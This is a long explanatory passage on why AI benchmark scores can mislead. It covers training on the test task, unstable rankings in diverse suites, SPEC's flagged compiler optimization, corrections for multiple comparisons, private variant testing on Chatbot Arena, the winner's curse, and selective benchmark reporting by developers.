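A broad benchmark suite can help reveal an inflated score on one benchmark. Suppose a model's results on nine benchmarks predict a score of 70 on a tenth, and such predictions are usually within 4 points. If the model scores 85, the developer may have tuned it for that benchmark, or test questions may have leaked into its training data.

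An unusual score can also have an innocent explanation. When Liang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 52.1%, another OpenAI model solved 35.0%, and no other model exceeded 16%. Code models did better on reasoning tasks in general, so the result probably reflected a real strength. Such a score is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by writing new questions of the same kind.

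Redundant benchmarks help here because they make the prediction more precise. But the method only catches developers who tune for a few benchmarks. If a developer tunes for all of them, the model appears to have more general ability, and no single score stands out.

### Training on the test task

Developers can raise scores across a suite without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. A developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the training data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark results. The paper does not regard this as cheating, since it is reasonable to train a model for the tasks people want done. But it makes comparisons between models misleading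 when some developers do more of it than others.

Researchers compared 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation in the main phase of training, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

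To check this explanation, they gave some of the older models extra practice and compared them with the rest. The practice created gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to those between the older and newer models. Giving both groups further practice removed the gaps.

A second test shows why a suite offers little protection. ARC (science) and HellaSwag (commonsense) are also multiple-choice benchmarks, but the usual procedure checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without showing it the list of answers. Newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark under this procedure. When the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the answers.

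Newer models were better at multiple-choice tests, but there was little sign that they knew more. The format of a test can greatly affect scores. In HELM, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when given each answer separately and 30.2%, close to chance, when given all the answers in one prompt with worked examples. A suite that covers many subjects in the same format will reward skill with that format many times. Using one fixed prompt for all models, as HELM did, does not remove the advantage of models trained on that kind of prompt.

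The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems may have taught the older models both mathematics and the test format. If so, the newer models' earlier advantage was useful to anyone who wanted help with mathematics, even if it did not show that their developers had found a better way to train models in general. The study also covers only models released by mid-2024, which are much weaker than today's best.

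Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that evaluators can detect or forbid such training. They propose giving every model the same preparation before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners accustomed to high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

Benchmarks can also agree more when models are equally prepared for them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), GSM8K and another mathematics test ranked models quite differently at first. The two rankings were much closer after each model adapted to the task through reinforcement learning. Some of the disagreement within a suite may therefore reflect differences in preparation rather than different abilities.

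Moritz Hardt, who worked on both this problem and the stability of rankings, still defends benchmarks as a scientific tool. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) discusses the objection that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Equal preparation is one fix that changes the test conditions without adding tests.

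### Why diverse suites give unstable rankings

A suite whose tasks are too similar is little better than a single task, but when the tasks are very different, small choices about how to combine them can change which model wins. Zhang and Hardt (2024) study this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

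Suppose that model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, so A ranks first. Then someone adds a weaker model, C, with these results:

| Place | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

Each model now has ten comparisons with rivals, two on each task. A wins six of them, B wins seven and C wins two. B therefore overtakes A on win rate, although neither model's scores have changed and C never beats B. B's developer could release C just to improve B's ranking.

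Zhang and Hardt show that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, applies to benchmarks that combine only the rankings from each task. If there are three or more models and the tasks can rank them in any order, no rule for combining the rankings can always meet three conditions at once. A model that ranks above another on every task must rank above it overall, no single task may always determine the overall ranking, and the order of two models must not depend on how other models rank.

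Averaging scores avoids the problem of added models, but random errors in one task's answer key can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90% and 50% on two tasks with yes-or-no answers, while B scores 80% and 65%. B has the higher average, 72.5% to 70%. Now replace half the answer key for the second task with random answers. A's expected score there stays at 50%, while B's falls to 57.5%, so A now has the higher average, 70% to 68.75%. The random answers shrink B's lead on the second task, which has the same effect as giving that task less weight.

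Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of these two kinds that would disturb real rankings the most. Among seven score-based benchmarks, the more diverse ones were also less stable, with a correlation of 0.96. Random answers could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the most diverse benchmarks, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks. For eleven benchmarks based on win rates, including three parts of HELM, they started with the top fifth of models and looked for weaker ones to add. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding weaker models could move at least one model by half the length of the ranking or more.

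These are worst cases, found by deliberate search. The search on the Open LLM Leaderboard could replace nearly all the answers for some tasks, which almost removes those tasks from the average. When it had to leave at least half the answers intact, it reversed the order of 13% of pairs. The results also do not show that diverse suites are badly designed, because if one model is better at mathematics and another at writing, their overall order has to depend on how much each task counts. Publishing the separate results, as Thomas and Uminsky recommended for other metrics, avoids hiding this.

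### How many tasks must a developer target?

The ranking rule also affects how much a developer gains from targeting part of a suite. For each model on a leaderboard, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They assumed this training would produce a perfect score on the chosen tasks and change nothing else. The table gives the number for the median model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. "Pairwise majority" means the winner must match or beat every rival on at least half the tasks.

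| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A few large gains can raise a mean score substantially. If a model improves from 40% to 100% on one subject, all 60 points count toward its mean. Under a win rate, the same improvement can at most move the model to first place on that subject, which may add little if it was already near the top. Models close to the lead need to improve on fewer tasks to reach first place under either rule. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by mean score, compared with one when ranked by mean win rate.

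HELM's organizers switched to ranking models by mean score in 2025, partly because a win rate depends on which other models are present. By Gordienko and colleagues' measure, however, the mean score is easier to manipulate than the win rate. Their calculation holds the set of models fixed, so it does not count places gained by releasing a weak model.

The assumption that training on one task does not help with others is also doubtful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised MMLU scores by training models on questions from other benchmarks, and the same kind of training removed the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag. A developer may therefore be able to raise scores on dozens of subjects without targeting any individually. But real training rarely produces perfect scores and can worsen performance on other tasks, which would make manipulation harder than the table suggests.

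### A compiler optimized for one test

Computer makers have dealt with similar problems for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes competing chip companies such as Intel, AMD and Arm, publishes SPEC CPU 2017, a suite of 43 benchmarks based on real programs that measures processor speed. The benchmarks form four groups, each with its own overall score. The two groups that mainly test integer arithmetic have ten benchmarks each.

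SPEC first divides a processor's speed on each benchmark by that of a reference machine. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the Nth root of their product:

overall score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N)^(1/N)

If the overall score is the geometric mean of N benchmark ratios, making one benchmark f times as fast multiplies the score by f^(1/N). With ten benchmarks, making one 50% faster raises the score by 4.1%, doubling its speed raises it by 7.2%, and a tenfold improvement raises it by only 26%. With an ordinary average of ten equal ratios, the tenfold improvement would raise the score by 90%.

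The results also depend on the compiler, which translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had an optimization aimed at one benchmark in the integer groups, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* quotes the ruling that the compiler improved performance "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC found that the technique applied narrowly, so a buyer running other programs could not expect the same benefit.

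SPEC added a note about this to the affected results and stopped accepting the optimization. ServeTheHome first counted more than 2,000 such results, then more than 2,500 in a follow-up article. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* gave the total as over 2,600. One compiler had influenced results for many different computers, including those from other manufacturers such as Dell, so the total does not represent thousands of separate attempts to manipulate the suite.

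Having ten benchmarks in each integer score limited the benefit of this optimization but did not eliminate it, and a gain of a few percent can still decide a comparison between similar processors. SPEC could identify the affected results because its run rules required disclosure of the hardware, software and tuning options used for each one. The rules also include procedures for results that do not comply, but they did not catch this problem until thousands of results were already public.

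The next version of the suite relies on both approaches. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an expansion from 43 benchmarks to 52, partly to reduce the effect of "cracking" any one of them. The improvement is fairly small. One of the integer groups now has 14 benchmarks instead of ten, so doubling the speed of one would raise that group's score by 5.1% instead of 7.2%.

The other changes make each benchmark harder to target. More of the programs now run on several different inputs, so an optimization that works for only one input brings less benefit. The committee avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions. It rejected llama.cpp, which runs language models, partly because a version that would work on all processors spent 95% of its time in a single loop. It also limited duplication by keeping one data compression program for each integer group,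 because the four it considered behaved very similarly. The new suite does not include xalancbmk. Madhav and colleagues helped develop the suite, which is too new to show whether these changes will reduce targeted optimization.

AI evaluators could copy the larger number of tests, the varied inputs and the outside testing, but the disclosure rules would be harder to copy because leading AI developers keep their training data secret. SPEC could find the affected results by checking which compiler each tester had used. An evaluator who discovers that one model was trained on a benchmark's questions has no comparable way to find other models that were. Evaluators could avoid needing to know each model's training history by giving every model the same preparation, but they would need permission to fine-tune the commercial models they most want to compare.

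## How often does one of many comparisons look good by chance?

A developer can get a flattering result by chance, without gaming a benchmark or training on its questions. A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, so a new model that is no better than the old one will still score higher on some metrics. The more metrics the developer checks, the more likely at least one will show an apparent improvement.

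Statisticians assess such results with significance tests, which start by assuming that the new model is no better (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if that assumption is true. The developer claims an improvement if the p-value falls below a significance level fixed in advance, often 5%. A false positive is a claim of improvement where there is none. By setting the significance level, the developer chooses how much risk of a false positive to accept in a single test. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests.

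Suppose a model is no better on any of m metrics and the errors are independent. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and all m tests avoid one with probability 0.95^m, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95^m

The chance of at least one false positive is 40% for ten metrics, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred. A developer who compares two equally good models on twenty metrics will more often than not find a "significant" improvement on at least one of them.

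### Correcting for the number of metrics

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five metrics, each p-value must be below 1% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the chances for each test, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5 × 1% = 5%.

The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It first compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, as Bonferroni does. If that p-value is below the threshold, it compares the next smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests remaining, and it continues until a p-value is not below its threshold. This still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose three of the five metrics have not really improved. Until the first false positive, all three are still among the remaining tests, so the threshold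 is at most 5%/3. The chance that any of their three p-values falls below 5%/3 is at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the improvements claimed. The developer again orders the p-values from smallest to largest and, with five tests, compares them in turn with thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The developer then finds the last p-value that meets its threshold and claims that improvement and all those before it.

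The table applies each correction to the same five invented p-values. Each cell gives the threshold and whether the developer may claim an improvement.

| Metric | p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.003 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, yes | 0.01, yes | 0.01, yes |
| Mathematics | 0.012 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.02, yes |
| Translation | 0.027 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | 0.0167, no | 0.03, yes |
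| Summarizing | 0.045 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | stopped | 0.04, no |
| Dialogue | 0.300 | 0.05, no | 0.01, no | stopped | 0.05, no |

There are four improvements without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and three with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer who wants promising leads and can tolerate a few false ones. Holm is better when a single false claim would be serious, and it never finds fewer improvements than Bonferroni.

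Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the metrics are correlated, while the usual form of Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. But correlation can make Bonferroni and Holm needlessly strict. If ten metrics always gave identical results, they would amount to one test, and there would be no need to divide the significance level by ten.

Correlation between metrics also lowers the uncorrected error rate. If the results for ten metrics are normally distributed and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 40% to about 25%, the same as for 5.5 independent metrics. Averaging the ten metrics, however, reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would. Correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of averaging but less than half of the opportunities for a lucky result.

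When metrics are correlated, their false positives also tend to occur together. Ten metrics produce half a false positive on average, whether or not they are correlated. But when at least one occurs, the average is 1.25 for independent metrics and 2 for metrics with a correlation of 0.5. Two or three significant gains on similar benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

### Must a model pass one test or all of them?

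Drug companies face the same problem when a trial measures several outcomes, or endpoints, such as pain and survival. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains when they need to correct for it. The usual 5% significance level in drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a harm. With ten independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false benefit rises to 22%.

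Whether a correction is necessary depends on what counts as success. A burn treatment might speed up healing or reduce scarring, and either effect alone would be worthwhile. If success requires an effect on at least one endpoint (an any-win rule), the company must correct for having several chances. One approach to migraine drugs instead requires an effect on both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. This all-must-pass rule needs no correction, because a false claim requires the drug to pass a test for an effect it does not have, and requiring it to pass other tests as well can only make this less likely.

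Requiring every test to pass reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. If each of two independent tests has 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time. With ten such tests, all succeed only 11% of the time (0.8^10).

The next table shows how often a developer who tests ten independent metrics at the 5% level would claim success. "Better" means an improvement that a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

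| Rule | Better on no metric | Better on one | Better on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-win, no correction | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Any-win, Bonferroni | 5% | 49% | 99.8% |
| All-must-pass | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |

The all-must-pass rule would usually reject a model that was better in every respect. For such a model to pass 80% of the time, each test would need about 98% power, which takes slightly more than twice as many test questions. The rule would reject such a model less often if the results were positively correlated.

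The FDA advises companies to be wary of requiring success on more than two endpoints unless the endpoints are clinically very important. Requiring success on every endpoint reduces a trial's power, but the FDA rejects relaxing the significance level to 6% or 7% to compensate. That would make it easier to approve a migraine drug that relieved pain but did nothing for the other symptom it was required to treat.

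Another option is to combine several outcomes into one, for example by counting any heart attack, stroke or death as an event. This leaves only one test, so it needs no correction. But the combined result can look good when a drug mainly affects the least important outcome, or when it makes a more important one worse. The FDA therefore expects companies to also examine each outcome separately. A weighted rubric creates the same risk when a response can make up for missing emergency advice with explanations that are easy to add.

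The guidance also lets companies report many endpoints without treating them all as claims, by dividing them into primary, secondary and exploratory endpoints. Primary endpoints determine whether the trial succeeded. Companies can test secondary endpoints if the primary result is positive. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because they do not support conclusions. Companies must specify the primary and secondary endpoints and the analyses before seeing the data. An AI developer could likewise publish fifty metrics and base its claim on two, but this is useful only if it chooses those two before seeing the results.

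Correcting for many comparisons can be counterproductive in safety testing. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for harmful behaviour, and the null hypothesis in each is that the new model is no more harmful than the old one. A Bonferroni correction makes real harm harder to detect, and a test that had 80% power would have only 46%. Skipping the correction would produce more false alarms, but these may do less damage than a missed danger. Failing to find a significant increase in harm does not show that a model is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

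A developer who wants to claim safety could reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence on every test that any increase in harm is below a fixed limit. Drug trials similarly use non-inferiority tests to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also increase their chances of passing by testing many versions of a model, even under the all-must-pass rule. Suppose 27 versions each clearly meet nine requirements but fall short on a tenth, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the tenth test by luck. There is then a 75% chance that at least one version passes all ten tests.

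Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that university researchers launched in 2023, became the best-known case of this problem. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard estimates each model's strength β with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

It then converts the strengths to points. On the conventional scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their contests, not counting ties.

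Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had privately tested many variants of their models on the site. The companies did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

From January to March 2025, the team collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, it attributed 27 private models to Meta, all from the weeks before the release of Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. The team found none from academic laboratories. These counts rely on the models' own answers, which may be wrong. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, so the counts may exaggerate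 the difference between Meta and companies that launched models at other times.

Singh and colleagues proved that the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single one. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, though a summary in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants. They could not measure how much Meta gained because they could not see the private variants' scores.

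They also ran two experiments on the real site. In the first, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two versions of a larger model that had each done slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

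The 17-point gap between identical copies is well within the range expected from chance, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. With that much noise, publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores would overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance alone, and some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

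The leaderboard's operators, now a company called Arena, disputed the size of the effect, objecting that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. In their own analysis, testing 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The same reasoning gives about 10 points for 27 variants. These gains are much smaller than the simulation suggested, but 11 points could still change a model's rank. Two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart, with four models between them.

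The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate picking a variant with a lucky score from picking one that voters really prefer. The note treats only the first as a bias and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The distinction is reasonable, and it means that much of the simulated 50-point gain need not be statistical error.

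However, the variant that wins the most votes may not be the most useful. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from the leaderboard's operators that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta first placed there was customized to appeal to human voters. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly downloadable version. Fresh votes would not expose this kind of selection, because the voters' preference is real.

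Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data is useful partly because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the leaderboard. Without any leaderboard data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 66.5% without leaderboard data and slightly lower with it, at 64.4% for the 30% version and 65.9% for the 70% version. Arena pointed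 out that a language model had judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the result does not show how much the leaderboard score would rise. It does suggest that developers can improve a model on this kind of prompt without making it better at everything.

Singh and colleagues wrote that only selected companies knew they could test many variants on the site. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many such models as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also promised to say explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

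The two sides also disagreed about how the site treated models after listing them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model early can distort the ranking if users later ask different kinds of questions, because the model's results reflect only the earlier ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three.

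The team recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, instead still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. If they release a tested model, its score remains preliminary until it has received enough new votes.

New votes work like a held-out metric because they weren't used to choose the variant. But the policy doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count toward the final score. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. The policy also doesn't require developers to reveal how many variants they tried. Willison raised a related objection to the operators' first reply, arguing that the community could have learned from the hidden scores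 how well companies were doing at building useful models.

### How many hidden variants can a lead withstand?

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions and no steady supply of new votes, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard. If the number of private variants is also unknown, readers cannot apply the usual correction for multiple comparisons. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many private variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

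Suppose a developer tests k variants and submits the one with the highest score, which beats a rival by M. The null hypothesis is that none of the variants is truly better than the rival. A lucky lead is most likely when all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so the calculation assumes this. With scores scaled to have a variance of 1, the chance of a lead larger than m is

P(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

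ρ is the correlation between the errors in the variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, partly because they are all compared with the same rival. For a given G, the remaining parts of the variants' leads are independent of each other, so raising the chance that one lead stays below m to the power k gives the chance that all k do. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m.

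Testing more variants raises the chance that one scores well by luck, but hardly at all if the variants are nearly identical (ρ close to 1), because they all get nearly the same score. Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve plots the largest k that keeps the probability at or below 5% for each assumed value of ρ. For example, if the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not show how many variants the developer actually tested.

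The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average, because a family of nearly identical models with one unusual member can have a high average correlation even though the unusual model adds another chance of a lucky score. Across a range of plausible correlations, 27 variants were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 395 models from the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested whether each model was significantly better than the one ranked next below it. Of these 394 comparisons, 391 did not reach significance even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors, when about 1.64 were needed for significance. A claim to have overtaken the next model therefore usually has no statistical support.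 However, neighbours on a long leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, and a model in 10th place may well be better than one in 200th.

Hidden variants matter for the few leads large enough to pass an ordinary test. The top model in the data set led by 2.61 standard errors. Its lead would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants under a Bonferroni correction. Using the curve, that limit rises to between 13 and 17 under the two main assumptions about correlation. With 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta on Chatbot Arena, the lead would be significant only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.69. Allowing for uncertainty in the other quantities raises this minimum to 0.85. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant under every correction in the main analysis.

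These results assume that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark scores. The guarantee does not hold when developers use the scores to decide what to train next, as they often do.

The audit also showed that when benchmarks of different sizes are averaged, the smaller one can contribute most of the noise. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and averaged their scores on MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems. GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the variance that the choice of questions caused in the average score. The variance of a benchmark score is inversely proportional to the number of questions. If single questions are about equally noisy on both tests, GSM8K's score has 14,042/1,319, or 10.6, times the variance of MMLU's. With equal weights, its share of the total variance is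 10.6/11.6, or 91%.

Adding a metric can therefore make a composite score noisier. On the same assumption, the average of the two benchmarks has nearly three times the variance of MMLU alone. The average may still be more useful, since it covers mathematics as well as general knowledge, but the small benchmark largely determines which variant scores well by chance.

It also changes how many chances the variants give for a lucky score. The variants' errors had a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions, most of which came from MMLU, but only 0.46 for the average score used to rank the variants. Using 0.90 would make hidden testing look like much less of a problem than it was. But the lower figure depends on treating each MMLU question as a separate random draw. When the researchers instead treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a block, the correlation for the average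 score rose to 0.92. The right correction depends on whether a new version of the test would have new questions in the same subjects or new subjects.

### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the model's true performance, even if every developer submits only one model, because the top scorer was probably also lucky. This tendency is called the winner's curse.

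Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much chance inflates the top score by simulating new leaderboards from the results of existing ones. They start with every model's score on each of N tasks, draw a smaller sample of m tasks with replacement, and rank the models again. The winner's score on the sample will usually be higher than its score on all N tasks. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier than the full benchmark. The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. Sampling whole tasks preserves the correlation between models that score poorly on the same tasks.

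The usual version of this technique, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the original test contained. It can fail when the best models are nearly tied, because the small gaps between their observed scores are partly luck, but the simulation treats them as real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the random variation large compared with these gaps, so closely matched models swap ranks more often.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split benchmarks in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 percentage points before the correction, and the average remaining error was 0.73 points after it. In a simulation where they knew each model's true ability, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

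They then applied the correction to the full benchmarks, which cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and other areas. The top score fell by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest corrections were for tests with only 50 tasks. On one of these, the instruction-following part of LiveBench, the top score among 81 models fell from 86.8% to 82.9%. When the top models are about equally good, halving the overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks.

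Xu and colleagues also grouped models into tiers when the tests could not clearly separate their ranks. They found the range of ranks each model held in about 80% of the simulated leaderboards, and put neighbouring models in the same tier if their ranges all shared a rank. The top tier contained more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on fixing 500 real software problems. On February 27, 2026, the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two systems were tied for first at 79.2%. The correction reduced their score to 78.3%. Each of the two came first in about 30% of the simulated leaderboards, but the third-placed system did so in 26%. The top tier contained 13 systems, and using 95% ranges instead of 80% increased this to 24.

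The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. That estimate is for the leaders of February 2026, so it does not show that the seven earlier records were false, but it does show that gains of this size are too small to establish a new leader on 500 tasks.

The correction accounts only for the entries on the leaderboard and for luck in the choice of tasks. If a company submitted the best of 20 private variants, the other 19 would not be in the data, and the true overstatement could be larger than the estimate. Testing on new tasks would reveal a lucky score even if nobody knew about the missing variants, as long as the company had not used those tasks to choose its model.

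## Which results do developers choose to publish, and how do they compute them?

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if someone knows how many comparisons there were. When a company launches an AI model, outsiders usually see a table of scores, but not which other tests the company ran or what the scores would have been under different settings. A developer can therefore select results both by choosing which benchmarks to publish and by choosing how to compute each score.

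Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. Outsiders can't easily establish the motive, because a score can be missing for many reasons.

### What launch announcements contain

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded which benchmarks 11 leading developers mentioned when they released 139 models in 2025. They picked the developers by their results on Chatbot Arena and their inclusion in Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the field. Four of the developers are Chinese, and the others are American or European. They read each release announcement and listed every benchmark by hand. They counted all sizes of a model as a single release, because some developers publish a model in many sizes and others in only one. Developers mentioned at least one benchmark in 112 of the 139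 releases.

The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in announcements from only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, which appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

To compare two models, a reader needs a test that both developers report. Given these shares, two releases picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time. That falls to 6% for the tenth benchmark and less than 3% for the fifteenth. Many launch tables provide a comparison by including rivals' scores, but the developer then also chooses the rivals and the source of their scores.

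Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present the benchmark, the third most popular in the study, as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence", while Alibaba used vague headings such as "text". The label affects what readers take a score as evidence for. If a developer presents a strong result as coding in one launch and as reasoning in the next, readers may credit it with strength in both on the basis of one test.

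Some of this fragmentation occurs because developers create new benchmarks, which start with one user and which others may adopt later. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, including ten by OpenAI, and more than half of the 36 were new in 2025. Companies have an interest in designing tests that suit their own models, but these counts are not enough to distinguish that motive from a real need for new tests.

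The study covers one year, so it cannot show whether developers have become more selective. It also leaves out model cards and technical reports, which often contain many more results, so a benchmark missing from a launch post may be in a longer document released the same day. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks tests for safety problems such as harmful bias, but developers usually report those tests in model cards. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements largely as "flexible narrative devices". Their data strongly support the claim that announcements are hard to compare, but are much weaker evidence of why developers chose the benchmarks they did.

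### Why a missing score is weak evidence

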